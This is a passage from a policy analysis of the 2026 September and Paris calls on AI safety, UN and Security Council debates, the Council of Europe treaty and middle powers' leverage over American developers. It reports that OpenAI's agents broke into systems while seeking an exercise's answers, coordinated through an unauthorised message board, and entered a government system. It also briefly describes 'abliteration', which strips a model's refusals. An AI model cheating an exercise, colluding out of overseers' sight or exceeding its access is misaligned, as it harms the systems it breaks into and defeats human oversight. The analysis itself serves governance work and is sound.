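The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is several times longer than the September call. It separates commitments made by all signatories from those made only by governments or only by developers. Signatories "commit" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which should particularly address cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would make results easier to compare than those in the Hiroshima reports. But each signatory apparently decides which findings are sensitive, and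 the list of what the repository "could" contain is only a suggestion.

On accountability, all signatories of the Paris Call commit to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. This is the strongest sentence in the Paris Call, but it applies only where a national authority has set or recognised such standards. France, Finland and the Netherlands can point to EU law. Canada and Britain have no law for frontier models, so there may be little to comply with there yet.

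Governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage that crosses a border. Recognising this doesn't settle, for example, whom a hospital in Oslo could sue, or where, if a model trained in California disabled it.

Developers commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That scope matters because a model can do damage before its developer sells it. But the developers do not say what would oblige them to use these mechanisms. The Seoul commitments at least had a trigger, which was the company's own risk threshold.

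The words "within their control" exclude models whose weights are already public. For those models, developers only acknowledge the risk that someone will remove the safeguards, for example by "abliteration", finding the internal signal behind a model's refusals and editing it out. They want to address this risk without losing the benefits of open models. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and Hugging Face distributes other people's, so a firmer promise would have hurt both companies.

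**Incident sharing.** The Paris Call's signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, including signs of trouble before any harm occurs. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Paris Call sets no deadline for reporting. Governments also commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal incidents that a company would rather hide.

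### Who signed, and when

The first September list has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, so it represents 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the following day, probably by counting Finland twice. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign. The United States, China and India did not. The call remains open, so more leaders may have signed since.

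The Paris list changed within a day. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. News reports were still giving the old numbers that evening. Nobody seems to have explained why Sakana is missing from the second list. It may have withdrawn, or an official may have dropped it by mistake while adding Japan.

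The table uses the September list as first published and the Dutch list of 10 November, the latest available.

| Signed | Countries and institutions |
|---|---|
| Both calls | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| The September call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, the European Commission |
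| The Paris Call only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |

The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic are leading developers of frontier models. Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images and Synthesia for making videos with artificial presenters. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier.

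### The two calls clause by clause

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Compliance with national standards throughout a model's life; no specific duty to test before release |
| Outside evaluators | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common standards | Governments develop and coordinate them | A common framework, a standard format for findings and a public repository |
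| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | None |
| Verification | A function of the possible institution | One of several areas in need of urgent results |
| New body | UN members explore creating an institution | Signatories explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Shared reporting and early warning, including signs of trouble |
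| Shutdown | Nothing | Developers build mechanisms for models they control |
| Liability | Nothing | Governments recognise the need for clear law |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments commit to confidential channels |

Developers retreated most on outside evaluation. They qualified their promise with "where appropriate" and again with "as appropriate", then added that their support should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase may matter most. A developer that already lets the British institute test its models could argue that this is its existing arrangement and that it has no obligation to an evaluator from Oslo or Tokyo.

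The Paris text also weakens the proposal for an institution, though this was never a firm demand. In September, leaders asked UN members to explore creating one and described what it would do. The Paris signatories would first explore whether any mechanism is useful, then work out its scope. They put this in the passage on incident sharing, so the mechanism might only be a shared alert system. They don't connect it to the UN or to capability thresholds.

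The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions verification only once, in a list of areas that need "tangible and immediate results", and makes no specific commitment on it. Canada's version omits the word. The Canadian page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one, so French officials may have added the word late, or Canadian officials may have used an old draft.

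The Paris Call goes further than the September call on shutdown, liability and whistleblowers, though it is weaker in other respects. It also gives companies a fairly good list of what a safety protocol should contain, which a company acting on the September call would have to guess.

### Why the wording changed

No participant seems to have published an account of the drafting, so any explanation has to be inferred from the texts and the lists.

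The need for the companies' signatures may explain the qualifications. The heaviest ones are in the paragraph that only developers have to carry out, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" reads like a phrase a company's lawyer would request. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord in September, and at least five of the nine companies have signed the EU's Code, which normally expects outside testing. They could probably have accepted firmer wording on evaluation, but may have resisted an open-ended duty to admit evaluators they had not chosen.

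The different set of countries explains less of the softer wording. Of the six governments on the first Paris list, all but France had already called for mandatory testing in September. Japan and the United Kingdom appeared on the list later, although the Dutch government dates all the signatures to 9 November. Both had reasons to prefer soft language, since Japan favours voluntary codes and Britain wants an agreement that the whole G20 can accept. France may have chosen the wording with them in mind, but the lists can't show that.

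The French may also have softened the text to keep the United States involved, since including an international institution would have ruled out a US signature. Bessent's presence suggests that they hoped for American participation, but the United States still did not sign.

The most convincing explanation is a simpler one, that leaders in September were making demands of companies, which is easy, while the signatories in Paris were making promises of their own. A government that wrote "mandatory" into its own commitment would have had to say which law made testing mandatory, and Canada, for one, could not have named one. If so, these governments want what they called for in September, but seven weeks later they and some of the companies were ready to promise only as much of it as the Paris Call contains.

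### The complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth

The day after the meeting, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, had said the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also noted that there are no shared risk limits. CeSIA, an independent research and advocacy group in Paris, had made similar complaints before. After the New Delhi summit, it sent out a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), a play on the seven "chakras" in the declaration.

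CeSIA (2025) argued in a press release that only an international agreement, not separate national efforts, can ensure that companies develop and use AI safely. It helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which proposes limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The Paris Call falls far short of this standard because it has no deadlines, thresholds or penalties, and no organisation is in charge of checking whether anyone keeps their promises. The September call would also fall short, because its signatories did not ask for enforcement.

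Other safety groups signed, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, and SaferAI, which had campaigned for the EU to use its enforcement powers early. Both are on the first Paris list. They presumably thought a weak text was worth having as well as a law. They may still agree with CeSIA's complaint, since a group can support a first step and think it is too small.

No government or company seems to have replied to CeSIA directly. The nearest thing to a defence is Macron's account of the meeting. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. In a post that Stanciuc quotes, Macron said the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone". That is an exaggeration, because Bessent took part and the United States signed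 nothing. The words "independent" and "public" also sound firmer than a promise to support evaluators where appropriate.

A better defence is that the Paris Call's promise of strict compliance covers standards that national authorities "recognize" as well as those they set, so the Call could become more demanding without a change to its text. If British ministers named their institute as a competent authority and recognised the standards it is working on, they could tell OpenAI and Anthropic that both had already promised to comply. A court could not enforce the promise, but the companies would find it awkward to explain a refusal.

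Britain has done the most visible follow-up. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on the evening of the Paris meeting that the British government wanted to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. The Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed three weeks later, addresses many of the same issues. Canada has focused on its proposed technology stability board.

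The Paris Call's own projects have made less progress. By early December, no signatory seems to have announced who will run the public repository, what the standard format will look like or when either will be ready. The promise to publish findings will be the easiest to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few months and anyone can see whether their test results are published in a comparable form.

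## Whether the UN or smaller groups should set the rules

Some governments want every state to help write the rules for frontier AI through the UN, while others would rather start with a few countries that already trust one another. The September call asked UN members to explore a new institution. The Paris signatories gave the UN no part in the mechanism they might create. US officials don't want the UN or a smaller group to have authority over national policy.

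### Voice, speed and who can veto

The argument for the UN is that everyone affected gets a say. A criminal can use an American model against a hospital in Nairobi as easily as against one in Boston, and a government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that most states have had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

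China also takes part in the UN, but it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. Suppose the G7 countries agreed that nobody could release a model capable of breaking into a power company's network unless the model had strong safeguards. If Chinese developers remained as far behind as they have been on average, one might release a similar model seven months later, possibly with public weights. The G7 rule would give power companies useful time to fix their systems, but it would delay the spread of this ability only briefly.

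Smaller groups are usually faster than the UN. An essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that the UN designed many of its procedures "in an era of telegrams" and that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Countries with similar laws and a free press also have more reason to believe each other's incident reports. The best argument for smaller groups may be technical. Very few governments can test a frontier model themselves, and a vote of the UN's 193 member states can't settle testing questions such as how many attempts an agent should get at a hacking task.

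However, small groups are not always quick. The platform for democracies that President Macron announced at Evian in June 2026 was supposed to be ready in September, but by late October the G7 had only a chair's statement.

Another problem is that the UN can't bind the United States to AI rules it opposes. The General Assembly can pass AI resolutions over American objections, but they aren't binding. The Security Council can bind every member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

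### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, without a vote. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues trace both to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by Guterres's advisory board. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had proposed an international panel to that board, so their account is sympathetic.

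The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They review existing research and publish a yearly summary of the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. Governments told the Panel to make its work relevant to policy without prescribing policy, and limited it to civilian uses of AI. The Panel has no right to examine a company's model, so it depends on what developers, testing institutes and other researchers disclose.

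The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. It doesn't cover military uses of AI. Governments don't negotiate rules there, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion at the end.

The United States let the Panel's founding resolution pass but voted against appointing its 40 experts in February 2026. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay also voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

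This was a sharp change from 2024, when the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and China followed with one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Each country supported the other's resolution, and both passed by consensus. They were easier to support because neither created a body that could publish unwelcome findings.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. According to Hickok and colleagues, Guterres also announced four initiatives:

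- an AI Child Safety Pledge
- a network for countries to exchange help in building AI skills
- a Global Fund for AI
- an initiative to make AI's environmental effects more transparent

None of these sets a test for frontier models. Two days after the Dialogue closed, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

About two months after that attack, just as the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel published a brief explaining how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two months is fast for a UN body, and that speed is useful to any government without its own testing institute. But the Panel was explaining an incident that had already happened, and it could only do so because there was evidence to review.

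### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called a meeting of ministers on AI and international security. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

The Security Council held its first session on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*. It held others in December 2024 and September 2025, but the sessions led to very little. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI that Slovenia issued with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025. Four of the Council's 15 members supported it, and of those only France had a veto.

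In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said France wanted another meeting because of the break-ins that summer by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which happened although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. OpenAI's agents, for example, had been trying to get the answers to the exercise they were working on. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

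**France.** At the meeting, Barrot compared AI to atomic energy in its early days and said the world now had to regulate it. Shang and Tan report that he urged countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Two days earlier, France had not joined the call for UN members to explore an institution. Barrot's speech is some evidence that France disliked that particular proposal, or disliked not having written it, rather than objecting to a universal body.

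**Britain.** Foreign Secretary Miliband said the company heads were right to tell governments that it "cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". But he planned to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Earlier that month, a peer had asked the government about its talks on an international approach to superintelligence. The minister replied five days after the Council meeting, citing the British institute and the measurement network Britain chairs but not mentioning the UN, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

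Chinese Ambassador Fu Cong told countries not to form "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology or force others to take sides. He wanted more open-source cooperation. The News International reports that China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls. He said any dialogue had to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. Under those conditions, one government could block an agreement, and companies would have no formal role. In December 2024, Russia had gone further and opposed treating AI as a separate subject in the Security Council, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*.

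The United States, through its science adviser Michael Kratsios, again rejected any new global governance structure. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported Trump's similar view the same day. American and Russian officials agree on little about AI, but both want national governments to decide on the controls. If either country holds to that position, the Council can't adopt a binding rule.

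### What the experts and company heads wanted

Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that the two Chinese developers were also expected to speak. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists neither among the speakers. If they stayed away, the Council missed a chance to question Chinese developers in public, which the G7 can't easily do.

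Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing and a way for states to check what frontier models can do and whether others are keeping their promises. Starting with a narrow ban is sensible because even rivals have a reason to agree on biological weapons, since an epidemic could reach their own people. Checking it would also give them practice before they tried anything larger. But checking is the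 hardest part, because a state would have to find out what a model had helped someone do without seeing every private conversation with it.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made the most concrete proposal, which was to require developers to share an agent's full trace, the record of everything it did. Hugging Face's timeline of the July attack covers about 17,600 actions over five days. With the trace, other companies could look for the same pattern in their own systems. Attackers could also learn from it, so somebody would have to decide what to remove before sharing it. Delangue was more worried than the others about a few companies or countries controlling AI, and he warned against using science-fiction images to frighten people.

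Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and for governments to license frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. This is a fair criticism of Altman and Amodei, who could limit what their own companies build without waiting for the UN. They would presumably reply that a rival would then take the lead, which is also the main American argument against a treaty.

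The Council took no decision on any of this. Barrot still called the meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible". That seems optimistic, given what followed the earlier meetings. The evidence that governments are paying attention is better. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier.

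### China's proposals

China has asked for global rules on AI since October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, and China published an action plan for global governance. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes consensus on global governance as urgently needed.

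Chinese officials argue that a few rich countries should not write the rules for everyone, that poorer countries deserve equal access to AI, and that the UN should have the central role. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which does not amount to agreeing to inspections of Chinese laboratories. China has also been adding to its domestic guidance. On 14 September 2026 it released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks.

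Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a ministry in Nairobi can run one on its own computers, and no official in Washington or Beijing can switch it off. After the American cut-off of June 2026, that is a real advantage for countries that can't build their own models.

Canada, Japan and the European governments have been wary of China's plans. They haven't set out their reasons in one place, but some are fairly easy to infer. The Chinese government would have influence over the staff and agenda of a body based in Shanghai. China also insists that each state choose its own path, a principle that would shield its use of AI for censorship and surveillance from outside criticism. And when Fu asks for public oversight of companies, he may mean oversight by each company's own government, which would give Canada or Japan no information about a Chinese model.

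Safety is another reason, because open-source cooperation makes it harder to restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous. The same objection applies to Mistral's and Meta's open models.

Relations with Washington probably matter as much as any of this. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU have all joined Pax Silica and depend on American chips and models. But most of these governments voted with China for the Scientific Panel, so they seem willing to work with China in a body it doesn't run.

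### The Council of Europe's treaty

Governments that want binding international law can already join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and is open to countries outside Europe.

The convention covers AI systems, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A country that ratifies it must ensure that people can find out about such systems and challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The country must also assess and reduce the risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

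The exemptions are large:

- Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It does not cover national defence.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, a country can apply the treaty's duties directly or choose other measures with the same purpose.

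The exception for testing could matter for incidents like those of summer 2026, which happened during tests. The option for private companies weakens the convention for frontier AI, because private companies build nearly all frontier models. A country could ratify and then rely partly on voluntary codes for developers. The convention also has no compute or capability threshold, and it does not require developers to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

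The first signatories included the United States, under President Biden, Britain, the EU, Norway and Israel. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Switzerland and Ukraine later that spring. Signing shows that a government supports the text, but the government takes on the duties only after ratifying it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In autumn 2025, a year after the convention opened for signature, none had. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office publishes the current number of ratifications.

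A slow start is normal for a treaty, since parliaments have to approve it and sometimes change national law first. The delay still supports the argument that treaties are too slow for frontier AI, because developers replaced their best models several times in that first year. The convention's supporters could answer that its duties concern rights, which do not go out of date when a new model appears. That is true, but it also means the convention does not deal with the technical questions that the September signatories wanted a new institution to handle.

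### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

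The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wanted AI companies held to account, as governments had done with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, so that people could trust those products. Most of that accountability comes from national regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, for example, but national authorities license reactors. A UN framework without national laws behind it would have nobody to license or punish developers.

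The Bridgetown summit also addressed a concern that smaller groups of rich countries tend to neglect. Participants wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, particularly in the Global South, and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted all countries to be able to develop AI, experiment with it and apply it as suits them. Countries must be able to run a model to test it, so shared chips could eventually help with safety as well as access.

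The deadline is ambitious, and Guterres will not be in office to enforce it, because his term ends on 31 December 2026, about five weeks after he set it. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation, so the United States can veto any candidate to succeed him. The successor could still make the framework the top priority, but member states would need to start negotiating almost immediately. A year is enough time to agree on a short framework of principles, but probably not to set up independent oversight with access to models.

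### What each forum has delivered

| Forum | Delivered by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | A preliminary report, a brief on the summer's incidents and several initiatives on access, children and the environment | Agreed tests or thresholds |
| Security Council | Repeated debates, and public questions for developers | Any decision on frontier AI |
| Council of Europe | A treaty text that binds countries once it is in force and they have ratified it | Specific duties for frontier developers |
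| G7 and OECD | A code of conduct and published company reports | Outside checks on the reports |
| Measurement network of ten members | Joint tests and findings on how to run them | Any power to act on a bad result |
| United States and China | A narrow deal on AI incidents | A role for other countries |

The smaller groups are ahead on technical work, mainly because of the measurement network's joint tests. The UN has done more to include countries that the other forums leave out, and has given them a shared source of evidence. Neither has stopped or delayed a frontier model. In 2026 the American government did so using its own export controls, and the EU demanded information from developers under its own law.

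The two approaches can be combined. A small group could work out a test, and the UN could later help other countries use it. The September signatories had something like this in mind when they asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms. But countries outside the group might refuse a standard they didn't help write, a complaint China already makes.

The next serious incident will give some evidence about which forum works better. According to a report in The News International, an OpenAI agent broke into a government system and Australia learned of it months later. If a channel set up by the G7 or the Paris signatories warned the next victim within days, that would be a strong argument for small groups. The argument for the UN would be equally strong if a victim in Kenya or Brazil heard nothing because its country wasn't a member.

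The case for the UN depends heavily on China taking part, and so far China's participation has mostly consisted of speeches and votes. The case would be much stronger if a Chinese developer let testers chosen by a UN body examine a model before release. If China refused while still calling for global governance, the middle powers would lose little by starting to set rules without it.

Britain wants G20 leaders to agree to its Manchester Compact in November 2027, though most countries are not in the G20. Guterres's year ends the same month, so by December it should be possible to compare the two texts, or to see that one of them doesn't exist. The better text will be the one that specifies who tests a model, who sees the result and what happens if the model fails.

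## Whether middle powers can influence American developers

Even a text that settled all of this would do little if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ignored it. To influence these companies, middle powers have to offer something the companies want or threaten to withhold it. Middle powers have customers, parts of the chip supply chain, researchers, public contracts and credible testers. They could use these to keep their access to American models, or to change how the companies build and test them. Changing how the companies work is much harder, and most of the evidence is about keeping access.

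### What a market is worth to a developer

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer or restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. How a company responds depends on how much compliance would cost and how much it would lose by leaving the market.

To illustrate the choice with invented figures, suppose an American developer makes a profit of €500 million a year in the EU before compliance costs. If it left, it would lose that profit and another €100 million elsewhere, because some multinational customers want one supplier for all their offices. It could instead sell Europeans a weaker version that avoids most of the rule. That version would earn €300 million and cost €20 million to make compliant.

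| Cost of full compliance | Result if it complies | Result with a weaker version | Result if it leaves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €450 million | €280 million | −€100 million | Comply |
| €300 million | €200 million | €280 million | −€100 million | Sell the weaker version |
| €700 million, and the rule covers every version | −€200 million | Not available | −€100 million | Leave |

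The developer complies fully as long as compliance costs less than €220 million. Above that, it sells the weaker version if it can. It leaves only if there is no weaker version to sell and compliance costs more than €600 million. It would therefore accept a small loss in Europe to avoid leaving.

The company could also ignore the rule. If its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. A 10% chance of paying that fine has an expected cost of €60 million, so spending €50 million on compliance is cheaper. If the chance falls to 2%, the expected cost is €12 million, and a company that cares only about money takes the risk. American trade threats can therefore weaken a European law without changing its text, if they convince companies that the Commission won't enforce it.

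Smaller countries have less bargaining power because a test costs about the same however many customers a country has. Suppose the same developer makes €50 million in Canada, would lose €10 million elsewhere by leaving, and would have to spend €70 million on separate Canadian tests. It would leave, because the tests would cost €10 million more than leaving. If Canada accepted the report the company had already written for the EU, compliance might cost €5 million and the company would stay. Mutual recognition would let Canada have a rule it probably couldn't sustain alone.

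### Products that Europe got late or not at all

The best data on companies' actual release decisions come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU.

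EU users had to wait for the top model only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app arrived 71 days late, though programmers there could build on the model from the first day. British users never had to wait for the top model. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it. Unclear rules add to the cost of compliance, because a company that doesn't know what they require has to prepare for the strictest reading.

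GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had held up any model, although Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, linked it to a delay at OpenAI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK. The data can't show whether the companies found the duties light enough to accept or did not expect much enforcement.

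Apple's new version of Siri is the clearest recent example of a weaker European product. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would leave Siri AI off European iPhones and iPads but offer it on Macs and Vision headsets. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple said the law would require it to let any company's assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps. It proposed to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in a safer route for rivals over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

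Regnier, the Commission spokesman, gave a different account, saying that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching and that the company had only asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Both sides may be right about the facts. Apple was free to launch, but only by giving up an advantage over its competitors, which may be worth far more than a team of compliance lawyers costs.

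This was Apple's second such delay, after one over the same law reported in DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). Apple is also keeping Siri AI out of China, according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, so even a huge market does not guarantee a launch. These cases show that European law can affect when a product arrives and what it includes, but none shows a developer changing how it trains a frontier model.

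### When European rules apply in Ohio

A European rule can also change the products people get in countries that had no part in making the rule. This is called the Brussels effect, and it happens when selling one version worldwide is cheaper than making two. Suppose a test for the EU finds that a model can help someone break into company networks. If the developer fixes this by retraining the model, it will almost certainly sell the retrained version in the United States as well, because training two frontier models would cost far too much. If it instead filters the model's answers, it can apply the filter only in Europe.

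Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and a leading sceptic about middle-power influence, accepts this mechanism. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he writes that companies can't feasibly develop a wholly separate AI product for each market, so a condition for entering an important market in effect regulates development. But he questions whether Europe could enforce a condition that really hurt the companies.

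Other countries can also copy European law. South Korea, for example, has adopted a compute threshold, though a higher one than the EU's. The EU Code's influence on the White House Accord is less clear. Four of the Accord's six signatories had already signed the Code's safety chapter, which probably made it easier for them to make similar promises in Washington. But the summer's incidents explain the Accord's timing better than the Code does.

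### ASML and the chip supply chain

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the advanced chips that American developers depend on. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls ASML's dominance a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Dutch. If the Dutch government stopped exports of the machines, chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC could not expand their most advanced production, and American developers would eventually run short of chips. Japan and South Korea supply other essentials, including semiconductor materials and high-bandwidth memory.

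Restricting exports of ASML's machines would put pressure on American developers slowly, because the machines already in factories would keep running. It would also hurt ASML and TSMC long before it hurt OpenAI, and Dutch taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a rule that benefited everyone. The United States could respond quickly, since its export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls controls on ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move" that might not serve Dutch or EU economic interests. Brookings, which favours a coalition of middle powers, also advises against using positions in the chip supply chain to apply pressure.

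A government's threat to halt chip production would not be believable if the dispute were over an evaluator getting too little access to a model. It would be more believable if Washington had just cut off that government's access to models or chips. ASML therefore gives Europe some protection against losing access, but does little to help it get models tested.

### Researchers, public contracts and testers

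A country with many AI researchers can hope to attract companies or grow its own, but keeping them is difficult. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and many people saw the sale as a sign of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such sales. Hiring researchers back is also getting harder. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (Leicht and Reed, 2026), an interview recorded in June, Leicht pointed out that coding agents already do much of the work at frontier laboratories, and that the best ones are American. Researchers who moved to a European laboratory without those agents would work much more slowly.

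**Public contracts.** Brookings estimates that EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year, about 13.6% of the bloc's economic output. Most of that has nothing to do with AI, but even 1% would be €20 billion, twice the public money behind the EU's tender for AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model that lacked an independent evaluation, possibly without a new law. Trade agreements limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but this condition would apply to all suppliers equally. Brookings mainly wants to use public contracts to give European, Japanese and Korean companies their first customers. No group of governments appears to have made a joint purchase conditional on frontier testing yet.

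Developers want customers and governments to trust their models, and a respected outside tester's assessment helps. Anthropic gave the first access to Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The British institute also got access. OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chatham House argues that governments negotiating as a bloc could appeal to the interest they share with the companies in customers' trust and in the stability of the systems everyone uses.

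This form of influence requires the fewest resources and has probably produced the most information. But the company decides what to do about the results, and it will be much more willing to fix a small flaw than to cancel a launch.

### What Washington can do in return

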